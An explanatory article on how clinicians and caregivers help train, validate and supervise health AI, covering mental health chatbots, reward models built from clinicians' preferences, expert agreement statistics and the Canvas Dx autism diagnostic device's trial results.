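# Clinicians and caregivers in the training, testing and supervision of health AI

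## Where clinicians and caregivers can influence an AI system

Hospitals, clinics and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate patients' risks, draft notes and messages and, especially in mental health, talk with patients. Clinicians (licensed professionals who treat patients, such as physicians, nurses, psychologists and therapists) help build, test and supervise many of these systems. Caregivers (parents, relatives and other unpaid people who look after a patient) take part less often. Both groups are usually involved for safety, because someone who knows the illness or the patient should catch the software's mistakes. How well this works depends on when they are involved and what they can do at that stage.

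### Predictive models, language models and the stages of their life

A model, here, is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. A predictive model takes in facts about a patient and produces an estimate, such as a 12% chance of sepsis within a day. A language model continues a text fragment by fragment, following patterns in the very large body of writing developers trained it on. Current chatbots are language models set up to hold a conversation. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) distinguish predictive AI, which estimates the risk of future events so that staff can direct their efforts, from generative AI, which includes language models and extracts, summarises and communicates information.

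This difference matters to whoever has to check the output. A risk score is a single number that staff can later compare with what happened to the patient, whereas a chatbot's reply can be almost anything. Older therapy chatbots gave only scripted replies, so careful writing prevented most of the danger. But designers cannot fully anticipate a language model's replies, as Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*.

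In training, developers adjust the model until its outputs fit a set of examples. Most health projects start with a general language model and either fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised collection, or write a prompt, a standing set of instructions, without changing the model. Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of mental health chatbots and found that twelve used fine-tuning and nine used prompt-writing, with some overlap. Validation tests the system on cases not used in training. It can include a silent deployment, in which the system runs on real, current cases and staff log its outputs but do not show them to anyone deciding on care. Deployment itself means using the system with patients, and developers keep revising prompts and alarm thresholds as problems arise.

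### One chatbot, from idea to use

Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to support teenage patients between weekly therapy sessions. Three people could shape the system: a psychologist on the project team, a therapist who treats a fifteen-year-old girl with panic attacks, and the girl's father.

Somebody has to decide what the chatbot is for before it is trained. The therapist could list the tasks she would hand over, such as rehearsing a breathing exercise, and those she would keep, such as changing the treatment plan. The psychologist could turn that list into written limits. Hudson, Phan and Randall (2026), in *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, reviewed 35 studies and found that mental health clinicians were likewise more willing to accept AI that supplements their work and leaves the judgement to them. The father might question whether the chatbot should be built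 at all. Firth, Aicardi and colleagues (2025), in *Technology matters*, consulted six parents and twelve young people about a tool that would analyse how parents talk about their children. The parents worried that it would misjudge neurodivergent parents, who may communicate differently. They also said that families lacked timely access to expertise and treatment, which a speech-analysis tool would not provide.

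The psychologist would write or select example conversations for training. The makers of TeaBot, one of the chatbots in the 2026 review of 21 studies, had psychology students collect 240 examples of distorted thinking from the therapy literature, and a licensed psychologist checked them. The therapist could add the indirect phrases her patients use to hint at trouble. The father's knowledge is harder to turn into training examples, but developers can use it to set boundaries. The developers of another chatbot, Ana, interviewed caregivers and used their answers to decide which features were acceptable.

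*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes validation much like the invented clinic's, for a real coaching chatbot from the American company Grow Therapy. Therapy clients have used the chatbot between sessions in 352,649 conversations. Psychologists at the company wrote simulated conversations to test it. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more of a prescribed drug than he should. Practising therapists also tried the product before launch, and their comments led to changes in the prompt. In the invented clinic, the father could do similar testing as a caregiver, by reading the safety messages as a frightened parent would at eleven at night.

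Once patients use the chatbot, the therapist can follow up on their conversations with it. Grow Therapy lets treating therapists read these conversations, receive safety alerts and switch the tool off. The psychologist now looks for patterns across many patients. Reviewers at Grow Therapy noticed that people describing panic-like symptoms were getting crisis-line messages they did not need, and the company adjusted the threshold. The fifteen-year-old would have been one of those people. Her father may see that she has stopped sleeping or refuses to go to school, which the transcripts may not show, but he may not know about the conversations. A national survey, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults have asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice, and most of them told nobody. That figure covers all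 kinds of chatbots. When a clinic prescribes one, it can at least tell the parent about it.

### Positions a person can hold during use

The chatbot is patient-facing, meaning its output reaches patients either directly or after a clinician approves it. The reviewer, a clinician who checks the chatbot's outputs or conversations, can do so at several points.

| Position | When the reviewer sees the output | What the reviewer can still do |
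|---|---|---|
| Approving each output | Before the patient | Edit it, reject it or send it |
| Supervising live | At the same time as the patient | Interrupt, correct, take over |
| Reviewing soon afterwards | Minutes to days later | Contact the patient and correct the advice |
| Receiving flagged cases | After a flag, an automatic mark that sends a case to a reviewer | Follow up on that patient; nothing for cases without a flag |
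| Auditing samples | Later, and for a fraction of conversations | Change the system for the next patients |

Grow Therapy both sends safety alerts to the treating therapist and has quality reviewers read conversations that score badly, along with a random sample of the rest. Trained counsellors supervised a chatbot called VCounselor live, watching its replies throughout its sessions. Such arrangements are uncommon. Most of the studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed reported no human monitoring during use.

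Human-in-the-loop means a person must act on each output before or as it takes effect, for example by approving a draft. Human-on-the-loop means the system acts by itself while people watch its overall performance, for example by auditing samples, and handle selected cases. Scult and colleagues defend the on-the-loop arrangement mainly on grounds of workload and attention.

Authors use these labels loosely. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes a safety protocol for Sona, a wellness chatbot that answers users without waiting for a person. Clinicians come in only after an alert, so the protocol is on-the-loop by the definition above. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (2026) applies "in the loop" to the care relationship, in which a clinician stays responsible for the patient and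 for important decisions but need not supervise every tool directly. A reader can therefore learn very little from the phrase on a product page without finding out which actions wait for a person.

"Human-centred" is a broader term still, because it also covers who chooses the problem and who designs the tool. *Recentring young people in AI for mental health support* (2026) describes a chatbot project that involved a group of 15- to 17-year-olds from the earliest phase. They had the chatbot made gender neutral, changed how it talked and added drugs, alcohol and sexuality to its topics. A chatbot designed this way could still run without a reviewer, and a therapist could approve every message from a chatbot that no patient had wanted.

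### Being present, noticing an error and being able to act

Claims about human oversight often fail to distinguish between a person being present, being able to detect an error, and being able to change the outcome in time. A person may be present but unable to detect an error, or able to detect it but unable to change the outcome in time.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to reduce risk. The person needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would avert it. They also need self-control, including the capacity to keep paying attention, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who can only observe, or whose stop button does not work, lacks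 causal power. Employers, as well as the person's own character, affect the last two conditions. Work so dull that any normal person's mind would wander undermines self-control, and a target for messages cleared per hour rewards quick acceptance.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) breaks detection down further. The relevant information has to be available to the reviewer, who has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Intervention requires a reviewer with the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible in the circumstances. If the invented chatbot shows the therapist only a weekly summary that leaves out the girl's remark about her father's sleeping pills, the therapist will miss the remark however attentive she is, because it was never available to her.

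In the Sona study, clinicians could not reach most of the participants who set off an alert, which limited what fast outreach could do. Over 30 days in the study's second phase, 172 of 650 participants set off at least one alert, through a questionnaire item on thoughts of death or self-harm or through something they told the chatbot. No alert is known to have gone missing. Clinicians began trying to make contact after 11.5 minutes on average and reached 73 of the 172 people. Of the 99 they never reached, 55 kept talking to the chatbot after the day of their first alert. One participant set off an alert at the start and could not be reached by phone, email or text. A month later the same person set off another alert, answered a text message and described concrete plans for suicide, and the clinician arranged a welfare check. Glasner and colleagues recruited participants from online research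 panels, so a therapist whom the patient already knows might have more success.

Reviewing an AI system without any power over it can also harm the reviewer. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, relay a warning from medical ethics about a "moral crumple zone", in which clinicians and patients take the blame for failures that began in opaque software.

### Automation bias and the arithmetic of flags

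Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have overruled it. For example, the chatbot might draft a message telling the girl to skip tonight's tablet because she feels sleepy. Her therapist knows that stopping this drug suddenly is risky, but sends the message because the last two hundred drafts were fine. Researchers can measure this bias in trials, but mostly not from ordinary records. Poursoltan and colleagues observe that a clinician who edits very little may be getting accurate drafts or may not be reading them properly. People can also be wrong when they disagree with the AI. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI extracting hospital quality measures from records, in which human error explained nearly half of the disagreements between the AI and the staff.

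Flags need separate measures, and the Sona study reports numbers for them. A language model read each conversation after it ended and raised an alert if it found signs of suicidal thinking. Glasner and colleagues tested this classifier on dialogues that four clinical experts had labelled.

The classifier flagged all 58 dialogues with active suicidal thinking, so its sensitivity, the share of true cases it caught, was 100%. With only 58 cases, however, the 95% confidence interval extends down to 93.8%.

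Specificity, the share of non-cases correctly left unmarked, was 99.4% (307 of 309). The comparison group excluded dialogues with lesser warning signs, which are presumably the most likely to cause false alarms.

Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are true cases. Among these 367 dialogues, it was 58 of 60, or 97%. Unlike the other two measures, it depends heavily on how common true cases are, and they made up about one in six of these dialogues. Suppose the clinic's chatbot holds 10,000 conversations and 20 of them contain active suicidal thinking. The same classifier would catch all 20 but also flag about 65 of the other 9,980, so its positive predictive value would be 20 out of 85, or 24%.

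After the alerts in Sona's second phase, clinicians completed 71 suicide-risk assessments, of which 41 (58%) were positive. This percentage is easily mistaken for the measure above, but it covers only people who answered and agreed to take part, some of whom were assessed more than once, and 50 of the 71 assessments followed the questionnaire rather than a conversation. Nobody knows the rate among people who never replied.

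### What would count as evidence

Evidence of safety has to concern patients. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. For the invented chatbot, this means showing that fewer harmful messages reach patients with the therapist in place than without her, or that patients do better, with fewer crises or milder symptoms. Both need a comparison, ideally a randomised one. Without it, the results can look better or worse than they should. For example, if staff act on a risk score and prevent the bad outcomes it predicted, the score will later look less accurate even though patients have benefited.

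Much of the evidence developers publish leaves open whether clinicians' involvement prevented harm. Sona's perfect record of alert delivery shows that the messaging worked. At Grow Therapy, human reviewers confirmed poor quality in flagged conversations about four times as often as in unflagged ones, which is fairly good evidence that the flags direct reviewers to the right conversations. Scult and colleagues also report that clients' language had become more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, but a language model did the scoring, there was no comparison group, and three of the five authors work for the company. These limitations don't show that the chatbot is unsafe.

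Interpretability usually means how well people can understand why a system produced an output. For oversight, the useful test is whether explanations help reviewers tell right outputs from wrong ones more often. Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, accordingly treat explanations as a support for oversight that does not necessarily give anyone meaningful control. Reviewers can find an explanation helpful without passing this test, and even catching more errors does not show that they have passed it. In a hypothetical set of 100 draft replies, ten are wrong. Without explanations, reviewers reject five of the wrong drafts and nine of the 90 good ones. With explanations, they reject eight of the wrong drafts but also 27 of the good ones, mostly because they have become more suspicious. The standard index of discrimination, d′, which compares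 how often reviewers reject bad drafts with how often they reject good ones, rises only from 1.28 to 1.37. It would have risen to 2.12 if they had caught eight wrong drafts while still rejecting only nine good ones.

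## Choosing the task and collecting clinicians' judgements for training

Clinicians who join a project after its task has been chosen can improve the system's answers, but the task may be one that nobody in a clinic needs done.

### Deciding what the tool should do

In the early 2020s, researchers at Microsoft, the company SilverCloud Health and Trinity College Dublin wanted to add AI to an online programme of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a treatment that teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that keep them depressed or anxious. Patients work through the programme alone, but a supporter, typically a psychology graduate with further training, reviews their progress every week or two and writes to them. In *Designing Human-Centered AI for Mental Health*, Thieme, Hanratty and colleagues describe interviewing 15 supporters about these reviews before they chose a task for the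 AI.

The interviews produced several possible tasks, including detecting risk earlier, explaining why a patient was stuck, and predicting early who would benefit. The team had removed everything patients wrote to protect their privacy, so the tool could not look for problems in their messages. The questionnaire scores were still available, and the team's clinical members knew of research suggesting that patients do better when therapists learn early that treatment is off track. The team therefore chose to predict "reliable improvement" by the end of treatment, defined as a fall of at least 6 points on a standard depression questionnaire or at least 4 on an anxiety one. England's health service already used this measure to judge its therapy services.

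Clinicians also helped decide which mistake the model should avoid. If it wrongly predicts improvement, a struggling patient may miss out on extra help. If it wrongly predicts no improvement, the supporter works harder than necessary and may disrupt a treatment that was working. Clinicians thought the first mistake was worse, so the team set specificity (the share of patients who don't improve that the model correctly identifies) at 95%. In return, they accepted a sensitivity (the same share for patients who do improve) of 66% for depression. Overall accuracy was 87.8% once a patient had completed three questionnaires. These figures imply that only about a quarter of patients improved reliably and that, despite the high specificity, nearly one in five patients predicted to improve would not.

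The team then showed mock-up screens to supporters in 13 design sessions. Some supporters feared that a run of bad predictions would demoralise them, and one imagined thinking "What's the point?" and waiting to hand the patient on. Another said they would trust the prediction over their own intuition unless they had a very good reason not to. The team kept the prediction simple and didn't suggest treatments, partly to leave the decision with the supporter. The sessions are good evidence of what supporters wanted and feared, but not of whether patients recover more often with the tool.

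Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani (2026), in *A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification*, started with a fixed task, which was to sort what a person has written into categories that a practitioner can scan before a first meeting. Practitioners influenced the categories used by the tool, DepressionSymp. The first version had five categories, and six practitioners each marked up five Reddit posts by hand before comparing their marks with the model's. The model had classed social withdrawal, money trouble and major life changes as "lifestyle", but the practitioners read them as indirect signs of depression. The second version had ten categories, including separate ones for social withdrawal, financial instability and fear of judgement. Eight practitioners reviewed it on new posts, and many estimated that it matched their own reading 80 to 95% of the time.

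The risk category caused problems in both rounds. One practitioner thought the model had mistaken a remark about medication for a sign of self-harm, and said they could trust the summaries without that category. Alotaibi and colleagues concluded that risk assessment should stay with humans. The feedback on risk was arguably the practitioners' most useful contribution, because it identified a task the tool should not do.

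### Labels, dialogues and written instructions

The simplest form of clinician input is a label, which is a category or score attached to an example. One label takes little time, but training can require thousands, and clinicians are scarce and expensive. For the first version of DepressionSymp, the lead researcher labelled all 939 posts herself because clinicians were hard to recruit. She used the standard psychiatric manual and word-classification software as guides. Practitioners helped design the tool, but no practitioner labelled its training data. The tool's word-overlap score of 0.91 therefore shows how closely it reproduced the researcher's choices, and Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledge that an output that reversed a sentence's meaning could still score well.

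Large companies can buy far more labels. According to a Russian news report, *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 260 physicians assessed over 600,000 outputs for OpenAI's health product in two years, or roughly 2,300 each. Even at that scale, developers learn from a bad rating only that the reply failed, and someone still has to supply a better one.

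Therabot is a chatbot from Dartmouth College that was later tested in a randomised trial. Its developers turned to expert-written dialogues after two other kinds of training data gave disappointing results. They have said in interviews that they first trained it on posts from online mental health forums, and it responded to despair with more despair. Transcripts of real therapy sessions were little better, because the chatbot picked up the "mm-hmms" and the clichés about people's mothers. It improved once the team wrote its own conversations between imagined patients and therapists, based on CBT and other tested methods.

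Writing dialogues is slow, skilled work, so it probably costs the most per example. Another, less obvious weakness is that the experts have to invent the patients. An invented patient is likely to state the problem clearly and respond well to good technique. Practitioners in the DepressionSymp workshops pointed out that real clients joke about severe trauma, or come across as desperately lonely without using the word. The writers' habits also have more influence on the model when the collection is small. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, note that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to fine-tune a model for a specialised job. A handful of writers could supply that many, and every user would then encounter their style.

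Writing instructions for a model takes much less work than collecting clinicians' judgements to train it. A psychologist can write a rule such as "ask directly about suicide when someone says they have no future", other clinicians can read and criticise it, and the team can change the prompt the same day. But the model has to interpret the rule in situations its author never considered, and two sensible rules can conflict. For example, a chatbot told both to respect a teenager's privacy and to involve her parents when she is in danger needs a criterion for what counts as danger.

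### Ranked pairs and what a reward model learns

People can often recognise the better of two replies more easily than they can write a good one. Developers therefore show a clinician two replies to the same message and ask which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, these choices train a reward model, a second model that gives any reply a score. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score highly. The usual formula for the reward model is:

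P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are the two replies, and P is the predicted probability that the clinician chooses A. The reward model gives the replies scores r(A) and r(B), which can be any positive or negative numbers. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where e is about 2.718, turns the difference r(A) − r(B) into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for reply A gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the clinicians' actual choices as probable as possible.

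The formula contains no term for safety. Suppose a man with bipolar disorder tells a chatbot that he has stopped taking his lithium because he feels wonderful. Reply A warmly says it is good to hear that he feels well and suggests mentioning the change at his next appointment. Reply B, which is blunter, warns him that stopping suddenly can bring on a relapse and asks him to ring his prescriber today. If clinicians working quickly through a long list choose A in 70 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, in favour of A. The reward model then scores warmth above the warning, and training makes the chatbot more likely to give similar replies in conversations that no clinician has compared.

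Switching algorithms would not fix this. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the chatbot on the choices without a separate reward model, so the chatbot learns the same preference. It might help to ask clinicians first which reply is safer and then, separately, which is kinder. The developer could then refuse to trade safety for kindness.

### Clinicians' part in changing ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a project that used most of these forms of input. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months. Between them they wrote ideal replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, analysed responses and advised on the overall approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and good and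 bad replies to them, and outside experts reviewed these guides. The resulting model went live on 3 October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. They found 39% fewer undesired replies in difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, 42% fewer where users had become emotionally reliant on the chatbot, and 52% fewer for suicide and self-harm. The announcement's headline figure, a reduction of 65 to 80%, is instead OpenAI's own estimate of how much less often replies fail to follow its taxonomies, compared with the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Because the company used the taxonomies both to train the model and to score it, anything missing from them would weaken the training without lowering the score.

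The clinicians' ratings are therefore better evidence, and they suggest that the replies improved. They don't show how much the clinicians contributed to that improvement. OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and began rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models. It published no comparison with a model trained without expert input, and it didn't report how users fared afterwards.

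Clinicians later advised on "safety summaries", short notes that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 to carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) credits psychiatrists and psychologists with helping to decide when the system should write a note, how much earlier context matters and for how long. In the company's internal tests of long single conversations, performance improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% where the danger was to someone else. The most recent figures come from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. OpenAI claims that, in its own tests, its newer models follow its safety policies in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model.

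### Checking whether the experts agree

In the October 2025 work, clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have agreed by chance. When nearly every reply is safe, two clinicians will agree on most of them even if they barely read them.

Suppose two clinicians rate 100 replies as follows.

| | Second clinician: safe | Second clinician: unsafe | Total |
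|---|---|---|---|
| First clinician: safe | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| First clinician: unsafe | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 90 replies, so raw agreement is 90%. But each of them calls 90% of replies safe. If they handed out those verdicts at random, both would say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of replies and both would say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually filled:

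κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa is only 0.44 here because, as the table shows, when one clinician calls a reply unsafe, the other agrees only half the time. Unsafe replies also matter most for training.

OpenAI's 71 to 77% agreement could be respectable or poor by this standard, depending on how often its clinicians called replies undesirable. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they called half of the replies undesirable, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they called only a fifth undesirable. A developer who publishes raw agreement should also publish how often the experts used each verdict.

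In a more detailed test by Jafari and colleagues, three psychiatrists scored 360 chatbot replies to invented mental health messages on eight qualities, such as empathy and severity of potential harm. They used a rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, and had trained with it together for 90 minutes. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by a common convention anything under 0.40 is poor.

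The lowest correlation was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot conveys its own limits. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 out of 5. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. The second psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the first gave 163 of those a 2. The correlation may be low partly because almost all the replies lacked the reminder, which left little variation to detect.

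Disagreement was also greater on dangerous topics. The psychiatrists' scores differed from their average by 0.60 points for replies that might support suicidal thoughts and by 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. That gap is statistically significant but modest on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists disagreed just as much about replies that might reinforce hallucinations as about those on suicide.

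*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found some starker disagreements among clinicians, who rated how safely chatbots handled simulated users at various levels of suicide risk. The most common kind, making up 27.5% of 229 disagreements, was one clinician choosing "best practice" where another chose "high potential for harm". Yet a language model that rated the same conversations agreed fairly closely with the clinicians' consensus, scoring 0.81 where 1 is perfect. Clinicians can evidently produce a consistent joint standard for suicide risk, even though they disagree completely about some conversations.

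### Averaging, adjudicating or preserving disagreement

Averaging is the usual remedy, and it works when experts share a standard and make independent errors in applying it. In Jafari and colleagues' data, averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings would raise the overall reliability from 0.27 to 0.53. Averaging works badly on boundaries. The average of a 4 and a 2 is a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view, and recruiting more psychiatrists who hold each view would only make that average more precise.

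Ranked pairs avoid part of this problem. A strict clinician and a lenient one can still prefer the same reply, because each compares it with the alternative, not a fixed scale. Jafari and colleagues collected scores, so their results may overstate how much disagreement would reach a reward model. Differences in priorities would still affect it. If 60% of clinicians prefer replies with a reminder that the chatbot is an AI and 40% find the reminder cold, the reward model scores replies with the reminder 0.41 higher. A chatbot trained to get the highest score may then include it nearly every time, leaving the 40% with almost no influence on what users read.

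In adjudication, the experts discuss the case or a further expert settles it. OpenAI used a version of this when it built a public set of mental health test conversations in 2026. Two specialists independently wrote scoring criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*. Adjudication makes sense when one expert has missed something, such as a dangerous drug interaction. Jafari and colleagues doubt that it would help with disagreements like those in their study. They quote one of the psychiatrists as saying, "There's no blood test for a good response," and argue that more discussion might only make the experts conform.

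The researchers may have given up on adjudication too early. The boundaries item mixed a question of fact, whether the reply said it came from an AI, with a question of policy, whether it should. Clinicians would probably agree on the first almost every time. The second is a real dispute, but someone could settle it once for the whole product instead of leaving the psychiatrists to decide it 360 times. The study also had only one psychiatrist for each of the three outlooks, so it can't separate a school of thought from one person's habits. Each psychiatrist scored every reply only once, so it also can't show how far they would have agreed with themselves a month later.

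Preserving disagreement means keeping every expert's rating, ideally with a note of the clinical approach behind it, because averaging the ratings loses this information. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to declare their approach before they start. When experts are sharply divided, they recommend making the chatbot more cautious or having a human review the reply. But a chatbot can send only one reply, so the developer still has to decide how to settle disagreements. In the worked example above, the developer has five unsafe examples to train on if both clinicians must call a reply unsafe, and 15 if one clinician's objection is enough. Training on the larger set will probably make the chatbot more cautious, but also make it send more crisis messages to people who don't need them.

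A mixture of methods seems best for most projects. Experts can settle factual errors by discussion, and developers can reasonably average ratings of qualities on which experts already agree fairly well. For suicide, psychosis and the chatbot's own limits, the developer should keep the separate ratings, re-examine any reply that even one clinician considers dangerous, and publish the rule it adopts and the names of those who chose it.

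## Using caregivers' observations and corrections

A specialist assessing a three-year-old for autism may have about an hour with him. In an unfamiliar room, he may not show the behaviour that worries his parents, or he may behave oddly only because of the setting. His parents have watched him eat, play and fall asleep every day, and they know what changed and when. They are less likely than the specialist to know whether other children his age do the same things. The caregiver's knowledge matters even more in dementia, because the patient may not remember last night and her husband may be the only person who can describe it.

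Developers can use caregivers' knowledge in four ways. Caregivers can provide data, for example by answering questions or filming a child at home. They can label data, as when a woman reports that her husband was agitated last week so that a model can learn which sensor readings go with agitation. They can change or reject a particular output. They can also receive alerts and act on them. Mistakes have different consequences in each case. A wrong answer on a questionnaire affects one child's result, whereas systematically wrong labels affect everyone the model later assesses.

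### How Canvas Dx combines three observers

Canvas Dx, made by the American company Cognoa, helps clinicians diagnose or rule out autism in children aged 18 to 72 months whose development worries a caregiver or clinician. Parents use a phone app to answer 18 or 21 questions, depending on the child's age, and to upload two short videos of the child at home. Trained analysts watch the videos and answer 28 or 33 questions about them. The child's clinician answers another 13 or 15.

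The analysts don't see the parent's or the clinician's answers, which limits how much one person's opinion can affect the result. A mother convinced that her son is autistic may overstate his difficulties in the questionnaire, but the analysts judge his eye contact and play for themselves. However, she still chooses the two videos they watch.

The 64 answers from the three sets go into a gradient-boosted decision tree, an algorithm that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The software then applies two thresholds. A score above the upper one gives "positive for autism", a score below the lower one gives "negative", and anything in between gives "indeterminate". Withholding a result this way is called abstention. Cognoa chose thresholds that met minimum standards it had agreed with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which required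 more than 65% of positive results and more than 85% of negative results to be right.

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based medical device for diagnosis of autism* (Megerian, Dey and colleagues, 2022) reports the pivotal study, which supported the device's authorisation in 2021. The study compared the device's results for 425 children from six American states with diagnoses by specialists who did not know those results.

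| Specialists' diagnosis | Device positive | Indeterminate | Device negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 63 | 58 | 1 | 122 |
| Another developmental or behavioural condition | 15 | 206 | 42 | 263 |
| No such condition | 0 | 26 | 14 | 40 |
| Total | 78 | 290 | 57 | 425 |

About 29% of the children were autistic. Of the 78 positive results, 63 were right, a positive predictive value of 80.8%. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are right, was 98.3%. These are good figures for a tool that takes a clinician about ten minutes. The 15 children with false positives all had another condition that might need help, and one specialist had diagnosed autism in a third of them before colleagues disagreed. The specialists' diagnoses were uncertain too, since the first reviewer disagreed with the examining specialist in 21% of cases.

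The device gave no definite result for 290 children, or 68.2%. The published sensitivity of 98.4% covers only the 64 autistic children who got a definite result, 63 of whom the device correctly identified. Another 58 autistic children got no definite result, so the device identified 63 of all 122 autistic children, or 51.6%.

Megerian and colleagues present a sensitivity of 51.6% and a specificity of 18.5% as the device's results if it could not abstain. These figures overstate the benefit of abstaining because they count every indeterminate result as an error. A device forced to choose would be right about some of the children with indeterminate results. Even tossing a coin for them would give a specificity of about 57%.

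### Why the predictive values changed after the trial

Cognoa later analysed the first 254 prescriptions that clinicians filled after the authorisation. The positive predictive value had risen to 92.4%, the negative predictive value was 97.6%, and 63.0% of children received a definite result. Most of the change in positive predictive value came from differences in the children tested rather than from greater accuracy of the device.

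In the pivotal study, 47% of the children with a definite result were autistic. Among the later prescriptions, 69% were. The positive predictive value (PPV) rises with that share, p:

PPV = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

With the pivotal study's sensitivity of 98.4% and specificity of 78.9%, raising the prevalence (p) from 47% to 69% lifts the PPV from 81% to 91%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

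The same effect explains much of a worrying result for girls. In the pivotal study, only 12 of 20 positive results in girls were right (60%), compared with 51 of 58 in boys (88%). Megerian and colleagues found no difference between the sexes because the confidence intervals overlapped, but intervals can overlap even when a difference is statistically significant. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for these numbers, although the study made many such comparisons and was too small to settle any of them. Among children with a definite result, 29% of the girls had autism, compared with 57% of the boys. Because of this, even if the device had been as sensitive and specific in girls as it was in boys, only about 69% of positive results in girls would have been right. A paediatrician should therefore be more cautious about a positive result in a girl, even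 if the device works equally well in both sexes.

Thresholds also affect the predictive values. Cognoa recalculated the results for the 254 prescriptions with a narrower indeterminate range, which gave 81.4% of children a definite result. About 45 more children would have received an answer, but 16 of those answers would have been wrong, with false positives rising from 9 to 22 and false negatives from 1 to 4. A wider range could have eliminated errors in this sample, but only about a fifth of the children would have received a result. A manufacturer can therefore make a device look more accurate by having it abstain more often, so anyone comparing two devices needs their abstention rates as well as their accuracy.

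The thresholds may change again. The FDA cleared a newer version in 2025, and according to Innolitics, which republishes FDA records, the clearance includes a plan that lets Cognoa retrain the model and adjust its thresholds. The published figures apply only to the versions tested in the studies.

The post-market figures are a weak test of caregiver input because the specialists checking the device did not examine the children. Two specialists, with a third to settle disagreements, judged each child from the same questionnaires and videos that the device had used. If a father exaggerated how often his daughter avoided eye contact, his answer could have misled both the device and the specialists. The pivotal study's specialists saw the children, so that study is a better test of whether parents' answers lead to correct results.

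### Who diagnoses the indeterminate cases

When the device abstains, someone still has to find out whether the child is autistic. In the pivotal study it abstained for two children in three, and 91% of those children had at least one developmental or behavioural condition. They were mostly the complicated cases, which take longest to assess. The device would still reduce specialists' work if clinicians acted on its definite results, and Megerian and colleagues argue that cutting referrals by even a third could shorten waiting lists considerably. An indeterminate result is also safer than a definite but wrong one, because the clinician knows to keep looking.

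*Integration of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Autism Diagnostic Device* (Sohl, Linstead and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of the device in primary care. Seven physicians who had already trained to diagnose autism used it with 80 children and diagnosed 60% of them as autistic. The device gave a definite result for 42 children (52.5%), and the physicians agreed with all 42 results. They saw the device's result before deciding, so automation bias may account for some of the agreement.

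The device was much less useful for the 32 children who were not autistic, because 30 of them got an indeterminate result. The physicians had to rule out autism themselves, from the child's history and their own observations. Only three of the seven physicians agreed that the device saved them time overall. Four said they were unlikely to always recommend it in place of further direct observation when the result was indeterminate. A physician without their training would presumably still have sent most of these children to the specialist waiting list.

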